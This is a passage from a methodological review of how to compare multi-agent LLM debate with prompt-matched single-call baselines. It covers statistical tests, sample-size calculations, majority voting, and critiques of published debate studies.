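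Debaters with different roles may also run on different models, for example the accountant on one company's model and the teacher on another's. The averaged baseline then needs one call for each pairing of role and model in the debate. To separate the effects of role and model, the experimenter has to vary them independently. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) did this for the task of writing varied comments, and found that telling a model which aspect to write about increased the variety of meaning far more than adding other models did. This result concerns variety, not accuracy, but an experimenter might likewise credit the mix of models for differences between debaters' answers that come from their prompts.

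### Instructions that arrive after the first answer

Suppose the starting prompt asks only for a solution, and the prompt for the first revision adds, "List your steps and check the units." The baseline prompt should include that sentence, because a single call can follow it. It should omit any instruction to compare the steps with the other agents' solutions.

Moving an instruction from a debate round into the single-call prompt also changes when the model receives it. A debating agent applies the instruction to an answer it has already seen, while the single call has it from the start, which may be an advantage. It is cleaner to add the instruction to round zero of the debate too, so that both arms start with the same complete prompt. If the aim is to test a published debate exactly as it was run, the debate prompt can't be changed, but the baseline should still get the instruction at the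 start, with a note about the difference in timing. Testing whether a second look at the answer helps by itself requires a separate control in which a lone model revises its answer.

Some published debate prompts contain very few instructions that need to be added to the baseline prompt. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the starting prompt and the debate prompt both ask for a bullet-point summary of the reasoning and a final answer in a box. The debate prompt adds only the other agents' responses and an instruction to use them as advice. Du and colleagues also repeated the answer format in both of their prompts for math problems, but only their starting prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning. A baseline that uses their starting prompt already has every instruction that a model working alone could use.

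### When round zero is already the baseline

If the debating agents have the full system prompt in round zero, each of their first answers is a prompt-matched single call, and the experimenter has already paid for it. With $n$ agents and $N$ questions, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ answered question $j$ correctly in round zero, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is the average:

$$\bar{Y}_0 = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}$$

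The baseline uses the average score of the $n$ answers because taking the most frequent answer would turn it into a majority vote, and taking the best agent would inflate its score by chance.

Round-zero answers also make the comparison more precise. The final answers develop from them and match them on many questions, which reduces random variation in the difference between the two scores.

The shortcut fails when useful instructions appear only in later rounds, because the first answers are written without them. It also fails when agents speak in turn. In one of Zargari Marandi's protocols, the second agent reads the first agent's message within the same round, so only the first speaker answers independently. Even the first speaker's answer differs from a single call, because each turn in that study produced two drafts and a judge model kept the one it scored higher.

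If the system prompt mentions later rounds, the model may give a rough first answer and leave the careful work for later. Round zero still tests the prompt as written, but it may underestimate what a single call can do. Running a separate baseline without the mention of later rounds, even on a few hundred questions, would show whether the underestimate is large.

### The same prompt and the best prompt answer different questions

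A prompt-matched baseline tests what caused a gain, but someone deciding whether to use debate needs to know whether it beats the best single call they could have made. The baseline for that comparison should use the best single-call prompt the experimenter can find, even if it looks nothing like the debate prompt.

The search for a prompt has to be equally thorough in both arms. For example, an experimenter could write ten candidate prompts for each arm, score them all on the same 300 development questions, and compare the best prompt from each arm on questions that neither search used. Testing ten debate prompts takes far more computation than testing ten single-call prompts, so the experimenter could instead give both searches equal computation. Either rule is defensible if the experimenter states it in advance.

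Tran and Kiela tested an extra instruction for the single call, which told the model to look for ambiguities, consider at least two interpretations and answer the most likely one. On MuSiQue with a budget of 2,000 tokens, the instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-call score from 33.4% to 36.9%. Debate scored 34.9%, which is better than the single call with the standard prompt but worse than the single call with the extra instruction. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's single-call score from 27.1% to 23.9%, so the search for the best prompt has to be repeated for each model.

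*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that several evaluations found debate does not reliably beat a well-prompted single model or repeated independent sampling. This is evidence about whether debate is worth using, but it does not show that debate has no effect when the prompt stays the same.

The prompt-matched baseline may be unfair to the single call. A debate prompt may include instructions to keep the opening statement short, since the details will come out in the argument, or to defend a position firmly. A model answering alone has the drawbacks of these instructions without the benefits. The invented scores below show what could happen.

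| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single call, plain prompt | 72 |
| Single call, debate prompt | 66 |
| Single call, best prompt found | 77 |
| Debate, debate prompt | 75 |

Debate scores nine points higher than a single call with the same prompt, but two points lower than the best single call. A study that reported only the nine-point gain would be correct about the effect of debate under that prompt, but readers could easily take it as a reason to use debate.

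The objection is a good reason not to rely on the matched baseline alone. Adding either the best-prompt baseline or all four conditions of the two-by-two design would reveal the problem. In this example, the plain single call shows that the debate prompt lowers a lone model's score by six points. A debate with the plain prompt would show whether the agents needed the debate instructions.

Nobody can prove that a prompt is the best possible one. If debate beats the best of ten prompts, an eleventh might still beat debate. The strength of the evidence for debate depends on how thorough the prompt search was, so the rejected prompts are worth publishing too.

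### Comparing answers question by question

Once both arms have answered the same questions, the questions on which only one arm was correct carry the information about the difference. McNemar's test uses these questions. Let $b$ be the number that only the single call answered correctly, $c$ the number that only the debate answered correctly, and $N$ the total. The debate's lead in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{N}$$

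If neither arm is better, each of the $b+c$ disagreements is equally likely to favour either one. For larger samples, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, uses this correction when there are at least 25 disagreements. With fewer, it calculates the exact probability from the binomial distribution, as for a series of coin tosses.

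Tran and Kiela published the counts needed for a real example. Their multi-agent pipeline splits a question into steps instead of running a debate, but the calculation is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| | Pipeline correct | Pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single call correct | 265 | 124 |
| Single call wrong | 72 | 714 |

Exactly one of the two systems was correct on 196 questions, or about 17%. The single call got 52 more questions right, a lead of 4.4 percentage points. The test statistic is $51^2/196 \approx 13.3$. If the two systems were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in 10,000. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the lead is 2.1 to 6.7 points.

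*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small-sample example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and breaks one correct answer. The new method leads by 35 points, but the exact test uses only the nine items on which the methods disagree. The two-sided p-value is 0.039, so even this large lead only just passes the usual 5% threshold.

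Comparing the two average scores as if they came from different questions would discard much of this information. In the Gemini example, it would raise the standard error from about 1.2 points to 1.9. For 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times from matching scores by question, so an unpaired comparison would typically need about twice as many questions.

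### Repeated runs are not new questions

Running each question with five seeds reduces the noise from random sampling, but the five answers are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If an experimenter enters all the repeated answers into McNemar's test as separate items, the result will look more certain than it is.

Zargari Marandi ran 20 events with five seeds and tested the results as 100 matched units. Let $m$ be the number of seeds and $\rho$ the correlation between the differences that come from the same event. The number of independent units that would give the same precision is approximately

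$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 units would carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. If every seed gave the same difference, that number would fall to 20. The published results don't include the correlation, so the size of the problem in that study is unknown.

The standard remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. For each one, it keeps every answer from both arms and all seeds. It then calculates the difference in accuracy between the arms, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. Ji used this method to compare a panel with a single call, keeping all six speaking orders of the three agents together for each example.

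Clustering can change the conclusion of a study. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. It also notes that two runs of the same model with random sampling can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) guards against this by testing its analysis on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A debate study can apply the same test by running the single-call arm twice and comparing the two runs. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, it is flawed.

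### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose a debate and its matched single call answer the same 500 questions. Only the debate is correct on 53 of them, and only the single call is correct on 47. The debate leads by 1.2 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.6, which is far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to +5.1 points, so the experiment is too small to tell whether debate helps by as much as five points or does some harm.

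To show that two arms are practically equal, the experimenter has to define how large a difference would matter. If the limit is two points in either direction, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between −2 and +2. Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The experimenter must set the limits before seeing the results, since anyone can choose limits afterwards that contain the interval.

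### How many questions are enough?

The required number depends mainly on how often the arms disagree and how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which only one arm is correct, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy as a proportion. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of questions is approximately

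$$N \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If the arms disagree in correctness on 20% of questions, detecting a two-point difference takes

$$N \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.20}{0.02^2} = 3{,}920$$

questions. A five-point difference takes about 630. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so small effects quickly become expensive to study.

Detecting a difference takes fewer questions when disagreements are rarer. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,300 questions at the 17% disagreement rate in the Gemini example, and about 2,600 at the 13% rate calculated from Tran and Kiela's counts for Qwen3. An experimenter can estimate the rate from a pilot of one or two hundred questions.

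The same formula gives the smallest difference that an existing study could reliably detect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared 27 combinations of prompt instructions on five models. It ran 22,140 evaluations in total, but each comparison of two combinations on one model used only 164 programming problems. With 20% disagreement, such a comparison could reliably detect a difference of at least about ten points. Du and colleagues used 100 problems for several of their tasks, so at the same rate they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 12 or 13 points.

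Showing that two methods' accuracies are equal to within two percentage points takes slightly more questions than detecting a two-point difference. If the methods disagree on 20% of questions, an experiment needs about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of showing this, even when the true difference is zero. Extra seeds can reduce the disagreement that comes from random sampling, but they cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

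### What to publish

- The exact model version, the date of the runs, the temperature, the length limits, the tools and the supplied documents for each arm.
- Every system and user prompt in full, in the order in which the model received them, including prompts for judges and aggregators.
- The single-call version beside the debate prompt, with a reason for each removal or rewrite.
- The treatment of roles, the score of each role alone, and any role that could not work without other agents.
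- The number of prompts tried in each arm, the rejected ones, and the questions used to choose between them.
- The answer parser or grading prompt, and the share of unreadable or missing answers in each arm.
- The number of calls and the tokens used, as well as any budget requested.
- The seeds or repeated runs, with every answer from every round, so that others can recover the round-zero baseline.
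- The four paired counts for each benchmark: both correct, both wrong, only the single call correct and only the debate correct.
- The difference in accuracy with a confidence interval that treats each question as a cluster, the sample-size calculation, and any limits for equality fixed in advance.

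## Do debate gains survive when a single call gets the same prompt?

Debate's gain disappeared in the closest test of this question. Wang and colleagues gave a single agent and several kinds of debate the same task description and worked example, and the single agent scored slightly higher on average. They used models from 2023 and small samples, so their result doesn't settle the question for current models.

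Few studies match the prompt even this closely. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) keeps every role prompt but has one agent play all the roles in a single conversation. In their study of single-call debate, Sandwar and colleagues gave each arm a different worked example. Zargari Marandi kept the prompts the same but compared three debating agents with three agents that never read each other's messages, and did not measure accuracy.

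| Study | Same in both arms | Still different | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Model, task description, answer format, demonstration | Debaters also receive revision prompts and make more calls | Accuracy |
| *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | Model, role prompts, order of the turns | One shared conversation replaces separate agents | Accuracy and cost |
| Sandwar and colleagues | Model, puzzles, presence of a worked example | Instructions and the content of the example | Accuracy |
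| Zargari Marandi | Models, prompts, base temperature, events, number of rounds | What each agent can read | Variety and agreement |

Only the first row comes near the process effect on accuracy.

### One worked example for every agent

Wang and colleagues divided the prompt into three parts: a detailed description of the task, a description of the answer format and a demonstration. They switched these parts on and off for a single agent and for four kinds of discussion, all on ChatGPT-3.5. With every part switched off, the agents received only the question.

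Two of the discussions followed the protocol of Du and colleagues, one with three agents and the other with six. In the third, called MAD, two agents argued for opposing views and a judge decided. Wang and colleagues designed the fourth, CMD, which split six agents into two groups of three. Each agent read the full explanations from its own group but only the answers from the other. After at most three rounds the agents voted, and an extra "secretary" agent broke ties.

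The discussing agents therefore received the same demonstration as the single agent, but they also received later prompts that the single agent did not. In CMD, those prompts tell each agent to treat the other opinions as advice that may be wrong, to avoid copying a whole answer, and to change the parts it believes are wrong. A lone model could follow the last instruction. Leaving it out of the single call could favour either side, because asking a model to review its answer can also lower accuracy, as Huang and colleagues found.

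In one published transcript, six agents discussed a question from FOLIO-wiki, the logic benchmark. The premises were that a certain insect is either a flea beetle or a moth, that it belongs to the family Chrysomelidae, and that the family contains no moths. The agents had to judge the claim that the family contains no flea beetles, which is false because the insect must be a flea beetle. Five agents answered correctly in the first round. The sixth had worked out that the insect was not a moth but still marked the claim as true. The discussion corrected that agent in the second round, but a majority vote on the first-round answers would already have been right.

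The scores below are averages over FOLIO-wiki, GSM8K and ECQA (a set of commonsense questions). Each lead is the difference from the single agent's score under the same prompt.

| Method | No demonstration | Lead | With demonstration | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.41 | | 75.63 | |
| Debate, 3 agents | 71.67 | +4.26 | 73.88 | −1.75 |
| Debate, 6 agents | 69.38 | +1.97 | 72.26 | −3.37 |
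| CMD, 6 agents | 70.75 | +3.34 | 74.46 | −1.17 |
| MAD, 3 agents | 63.42 | −3.99 | 70.04 | −5.59 |

Three of the four discussions beat a single call when the prompt had no demonstration, but none did when it included one. Going from three debaters to six lowered the average score under both prompts.

The leads without a demonstration rest on few questions, however. The three-agent debate answered nine more questions correctly than the single agent on GSM8K and four more on ECQA, out of 100 each. On the 460 FOLIO-wiki questions, it was one behind. The debate's average lead of 4.26 points comes entirely from those 13 questions in two small samples. GSM8K also shows the largest change when the prompt includes a demonstration, which raised the single agent's score from 69 to 83 but the three-agent debate's only from 78 to 81.

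On ECQA, the demonstration raised the single agent's score by four points and lowered the scores of both debates and CMD by one or two points each. A drop of one or two questions in a hundred is too small to need an explanation, though Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion among copies of one model leads to overthinking on questions that depend more on knowledge than on deduction.

### Does discussion win only without a demonstration?

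Wang and colleagues write in their published abstract that discussion beats a single agent "only when there is no demonstration in the prompt". The averages fit this claim, but the detailed FOLIO-wiki results in their preprint fit it less well.

| Parts of the prompt | Single agent | Debate, 3 | Debate, 6 | CMD | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70.22 | 70.00 | 69.13 | 73.26 | 64.13 |
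| Task description | 73.26 | 75.65 | 76.30 | 74.13 | 74.13 |
| Answer format | 71.30 | 71.96 | 71.74 | 73.89 | 68.91 |
| Task description and answer format | 73.91 | 70.22 | 70.00 | 71.09 | 71.96 |
| All three, including the demonstration | 76.09 | 75.65 | 74.78 | 77.39 | 74.13 |

In the first four rows, discussion beat a single agent without a demonstration in eight of 16 comparisons. It won all four comparisons with the task description alone and lost all four with both the task description and the answer format. In the last row, with the demonstration, CMD still led the single agent by 1.3 points, or six questions out of 460.

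These numbers better support a weaker claim, that a stronger prompt usually helped the single agent more than it helped the discussions, and that the best discussion and the best single agent ended close together. The six-agent debate reached its best score, 76.30, with no demonstration, and the single agent's best score was 76.09, one question lower. On FOLIO-wiki, an experimenter who searched for the best prompt in each arm would have found almost no difference between this debate and a single agent.

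An improved prompt could erase a debate gain for a simple reason. Debate corrects some wrong answers and spoils some correct ones. Wang and colleagues identify the second problem, in which an agent abandons its correct answer for a mistaken consensus, as the most common error in their discussions. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and $s$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

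$$\Delta = f(1-a) - sa$$

Suppose debate corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 8% of correct ones. If the first answers are 69% accurate, debate adds 9.3 points and removes 5.5, for a gain of 3.8. If adding a demonstration to the prompt raises the accuracy of the first answers to 83%, debate adds only 5.1 points and removes 6.6, for a loss of 1.5. These rates are invented, and in practice they would probably change with the prompt too. But the example shows that debate can raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another even if both rates stay the same. If this explanation is right, a stronger model should reduce the gain in the same way as a better prompt.

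Mixing models complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues also tested CMD and ReConcile in discussions among ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Bard, all now obsolete. ReConcile is a round-table discussion in which agents state their confidence and their votes are weighted by it.

| Average accuracy | No demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three single agents | 67.60 | 72.62 |
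| Best single agent, Gemini Pro | 74.38 | 78.59 |
| ReConcile | 76.11 | 78.36 |
| CMD | 76.93 | 78.66 |

The means in the first row are calculated from the published scores. With a demonstration, both discussions beat the average member by about six points, so people using the weaker models would, on average, get better scores from a discussion. But the demonstration again removed the lead over the strongest single agent, Gemini Pro. Both discussions led it by about two points without the demonstration, and neither led it by more than a tenth of a point with one. On FOLIO-wiki alone, CMD still led by 2.2 points with the demonstration.

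### One agent playing all the roles

A multi-agent system that beats a single call may still not need several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests this by running the system's prompts through one conversation. A workflow here is a program that passes a task through calls with different jobs, such as a solver, a reviewer and a formatter. It is homogeneous if every call uses the same model.

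The single-agent version works in four steps:

1. The program opens a conversation with the task and some general instructions.
2. It selects the next role by the workflow's own rules and adds that role's prompt to the end of the conversation.
3. The model replies, and the program runs any tool that the role requires and adds the result.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the workflow ends.

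The paper includes a short proof that the two versions are equivalent under certain conditions. The tools must return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history, and both versions must use either deterministic decoding or the same random draws. If $H_T$ is the full transcript after $T$ steps, then

$$H_T^{\text{single}} \overset{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}}$$

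which means that both versions produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The reason is that an agent in such a system is only a prompt and a history. If the same model receives the same text, it does not matter whether the program calls it one agent or three.

The proof assumes that the model sees the same history at each step in both versions. A standard answer debate breaks this assumption when it runs in one shared conversation. In a standard debate on the earlier pen problem, the accountant and the shopkeeper both answer alone in round zero. In a single conversation, the shopkeeper reads the accountant's answer before giving its own first answer, and may copy a mistake. The program could hide the accountant's message for that turn, but the paper's implementation keeps all previous context, so it is more like a debate in which agents speak in order than one that starts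 with independent answers.

The role prompts also change position, though their wording stays exactly the same. A separate agent would receive its role in a system prompt at the start, while the single-agent version adds it at the end, in effect as a user message. This saves computation because the model can reuse its stored calculations for the earlier text, known as the KV cache, and process only the new text. If a 200-token question leads to four replies of 300 tokens each, separate agents without a shared cache would process 200, 500, 800 and 1,100 tokens of input, or 2,600 in total, ignoring the role prompts. One cached conversation would process 1,100. However, a model may follow a user message less strictly than a system prompt.

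The single agent performed as well as the homogeneous workflows at lower cost. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, with further tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 8B. The tasks included programming, math problems, questions about documents, shopping queries and travel plans, and each result is the average of three trials.

This is evidence against the need for separate agents, but the baseline goes through the same sequence of roles rather than making a single call, so it can still review and revise its work. If a reviewer's turn corrects the solver's mistake, both versions benefit, so this design does not measure the process effect.

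A second part of the paper comes closer to replacing agents with instructions. It introduces OneFlow, an automatic search that starts from a plain single call and tries 20 rounds of changes. One model proposes new workflows and another revises them to reduce the cost. The search tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer, more complete system prompts. These workflows perform about as well as those from existing methods, which suggests that extra text in the prompt can partly replace extra agents. However, the search subtracts cost from each candidate's score, so it favours small workflows by design.

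The search also makes a comparison with the plain single-call baselines uneven. OneFlow tests its candidates on a fifth of each dataset, which is 33 problems for the programming benchmark HumanEval. The plain baselines use standard prompts written by hand. If the searched workflow outperformed them, its lead would include the benefit of 20 rounds of prompt improvement.

In a pilot test, the single-agent approach also matched one automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a lower cost. The two systems differed in both their models and how the work was organized, so this result only compares them as whole systems.

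### A debate inside one response

Sandwar and colleagues went further and put all the debaters into one response, so both arms used the same number of calls. Both arms also used the same decoding settings, which left the prompt as the only difference. Their gains are therefore prompt effects by the definition used here, even though the longer prompt contains instructions for a debate.

Those gains depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. The scores below are for simulated debates among five characters on the grid puzzles.

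| Model | Easy, ordinary reasoning | Easy, simulated debate | Hard, ordinary reasoning | Hard, simulated debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.0 | 54.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 68.2 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 86.4 | 10.9 | 15.4 |

The percentages fit a set of about 44 easy and 156 hard puzzles. By that count, GPT-4o mini solved ten fewer easy puzzles and one more hard puzzle with the simulated debate. Sandwar and colleagues observed that this smaller model often went off on tangents or repeated its mistakes during the debate. Real debates can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, but here there was no other agent to mislead the model.

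Claude had the most favourable result, a reported rise from 28.9% to 37.0% over all grid puzzles. Its separate scores for easy and hard puzzles do not support a gain that large. If Claude faced the same mix of puzzles as GPT-4o mini, its total should have risen only four points, from about 27% to about 31%. An experiment with 200 puzzles and a 20% disagreement rate can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, so even an eight-point gain would be uncertain.

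The way the number of characters was chosen adds to the uncertainty. Sandwar and colleagues ran more than 30 evaluations with two to 15 characters. Five worked best on the grid puzzles and seven on the multiple-choice version. They report results for these settings on the same puzzles they used to choose them, which favours the debate prompt unless the ordinary prompt is tuned similarly.

On the multiple-choice puzzles with seven characters, accuracy rose by 3.5 points for GPT-4o mini, 4 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude. GPT-4o's blank answers also fell from 8% to zero. If half of those became correct, that would account for its whole 4-point gain. Claude had left only 2% blank, so most of its gain must have another source.

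The worked example in the multiple-choice debate prompt is faulty. The task is to work out who owns the fish in a row of four houses, each with one nationality, roof colour and pet. The debaters put the red roof on house 1 and the blue roof on house 2. That leaves green and yellow for the last two houses, and one clue puts green to the left of yellow, so house 4 must have the yellow roof. The debaters also put the bird in house 4, which contradicts a clue that the bird lives next door to the yellow roof. The clues also allow either the American or the Canadian to own the fish, so the puzzle has no single answer.

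Models still scored higher with this prompt, so the example may have taught them the format of a debate more than sound reasoning. A correct example might have produced a larger gain. To separate these effects, an experimenter could use the same puzzle and correct solution in both prompts, written as ordinary reasoning in one and as a debate in the other. This study had no arm with separate agents, and adding one would show whether a real exchange adds anything to the simulated one.

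### Matched prompts and a different outcome

Debate might improve something other than accuracy, such as the variety of arguments that a group considers. Zargari Marandi's forecasting experiment is well suited to testing this because the prompts matched. The agents ran for two rounds on three different models with 3 to 21 billion parameters.

Debate took three forms. In the current-round form, each agent read what the others had already written in that round. In the previous-round form, each agent read only the others' messages from the round before. The ranked form added a judge model that scored the agents after round one, usually let the higher-scoring ones speak earlier, and silenced the lowest-ranked agent in round two.

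Zargari Marandi measured variety by comparing words. For two responses with word sets $A$ and $B$, the difference is

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the score is the average over all pairs of agents. Agreement, called consensus formation, is the share by which the variance of the agents' forecasts fell between the first round and the last, with any negative value set to zero.

| Condition | Variety of words | Consensus formation |
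|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.717 | 0.325 |
| Debate, current round | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Debate, previous round | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Debate, ranked | 0.639 | 0.647 |

All three debates had less varied wording than the agents that did not interact. The differences were between 0.054 and 0.078, each with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The repeated runs of each event probably make these results look more certain than they are.

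The no-interaction condition matters even more for agreement. Agents scored 0.359 in the previous-round debate and 0.325 when they never saw another agent's message, a difference that was far from significant. The current-round debate did not differ significantly from no interaction either. Without the no-interaction condition, the score of 0.359 would look like clear evidence that the agents had persuaded each other.

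Because the scoring rule sets negative scores to zero, it can create apparent agreement from chance variation. Suppose the variance of the forecasts is 4 in the first round of two runs, and chance lowers it to 2 in one run and raises it to 6 in the other. The average variance is still 4, but the first run scores 0.5 and the second scores 0 instead of −0.5, so the average score is 0.25. Since this bias affects every condition, only the difference from the no-interaction score can show an effect of debate.

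The ranked debate did differ clearly, by 0.322. Part of this difference may come from silencing an agent. If the final variance includes only the two agents that spoke, and the formula divides by the number of agents, silencing one at random would lower the variance by about 25% on average, even if no agent changed its forecast. Silencing the agent with the most unusual forecast would lower it further. A control that silences an agent without showing the others any messages would separate this effect from persuasion.

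Differences in wording are also weak evidence of differences in ideas. "Prices will rise" and "costs will climb" make almost the same claim, but they share only one of their five distinct words and so score 0.8 for variety. Debaters who name each other and state whether they agree will share more words even if their arguments differ.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measures variety in both words and meaning, and finds that one can increase without the other. The study compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents. Larger systems used more varied words, but their variety of meaning did not consistently increase. Removing the agents' memory of earlier rounds increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of meaning, both within a run and between runs. The study had only 12 runs for each of the smaller sizes and six for ten agents, and the ten-agent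 runs stopped after 30 rounds. Even so, because the two measures can change independently, Zargari Marandi's result cannot establish that debate narrowed the range of ideas.

Together, these studies are enough to reject a plain single call as the only baseline. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on accuracy, finding that a demonstration in the prompt removed debate's average lead. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that one agent can often replace several, but that agent still takes several turns. None of these studies compares a current model's single call with a debate under an identical prompt on thousands of questions, so debate may still add a few points to a well-prompted model's accuracy. The lead that Wang and colleagues found without a demonstration also cannot yet be attributed to argument, because a debate of three agents over three rounds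 makes nine attempts at a question and the single agent makes one.

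## Is the remaining gain only extra samples and extra computation?

Giving a single call the debate's system prompt makes the comparison fairer, but the debate still gets more attempts at the question and uses far more tokens. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, a debate scored 90.0% with 21,472 tokens per question, and a single agent scored 85.0% with 1,473. The debate used nearly fifteen times as many tokens, which might have produced the five-point gain even without any argument between agents.

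### What a vote adds without discussion

The simplest way to use extra calls is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two options and each of three independent samples is correct with probability 0.7. The majority is correct if all three samples are correct or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote adds 8.4 points, although the samples are generated independently. A vote over five samples would score 83.7%, and a vote over nine would score 90.1%. Under these assumptions, a nine-call debate would have to score above 90.1% to beat a vote with the same number of calls.

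Voting can also lower accuracy. With two options, if each sample is correct with probability 0.4, a vote of three is correct with probability 0.352. But with more than two options, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes, for example when two of five samples give it and the other three each give a different wrong answer.

Samples from the same model tend to share errors, which makes voting less useful. Let $p$ be the accuracy of one sample and $\rho$ the correlation between the correctness of any two. In a simple model, all three samples are right or wrong together with probability $\rho$, and are independent otherwise. The accuracy of the vote is then

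$$A = \rho p + (1-\rho)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the vote scores 74.2%, so half the gain is lost. With $\rho = 1$, the vote adds nothing.

A mixture of easy and hard questions has a similar effect. If samples are correct with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, their average accuracy is still 70%, but a vote of three scores only 73.6%. If they are always correct on half the questions and correct with probability 0.4 on the others, voting lowers the score from 70% to 67.6%.

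Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B helped much more on arithmetic than on professional medicine questions from MMLU. On arithmetic, a single agent averaged 81.4% and the vote scored 99.0%. On the medical questions, the scores were 78.7% and 79.4%. If each agent independently had a 78.7% chance of answering each medical question correctly, the vote would have scored at least 93%. One likely reason is that arithmetic mistakes produce many different wrong numbers, while most samples can choose the same tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

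### Splitting debate into a vote and a discussion

In a standard debate, the answers from round zero are already enough for a vote. Choi and colleagues used this to split debate's gain into two parts. Let $S$ be the average accuracy of a single agent, $V_0$ the accuracy of a vote on the first answers and $V_T$ the accuracy of the vote after $T$ rounds of discussion:

$$V_T - S = (V_0 - S) + (V_T - V_0)$$

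The first part of the gain comes from having several samples, and the second from everything after that. The experiments used five agents at a temperature of 1.0 on seven benchmarks with 100 to 300 questions each. The debates below had two rounds of discussion, and every agent read all the others' answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen single | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama single | Llama debate | Llama vote |
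|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
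| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF, it picks which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. On average, voting added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, and discussion then lowered each model's average by about three points. Voting took five calls, while debate took 15. With five rounds of discussion, which took 30 calls, debate's averages fell further, to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama.

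The averages exaggerate the vote's advantage for Qwen. Debate beat the vote on four of the seven benchmarks and tied on a fifth, and without arithmetic it would average 73.4%, against 73.2% for the vote. Debate's lead in formal logic is only two questions out of 126, though, and elsewhere the paper gives the same debate a score of 52.4%, which would put it behind the vote. For Llama, the vote would still lead by 2.5 points without arithmetic. These results show little benefit from discussion, but clear harm only on some tasks, especially Qwen's arithmetic.

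The method used to extract answers can reverse the result. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a labelled pair of curly brackets, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K with voting and 88.7% with debate. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. An experimenter using that method would have credited debate with an advantage that disappears with reliable extraction.

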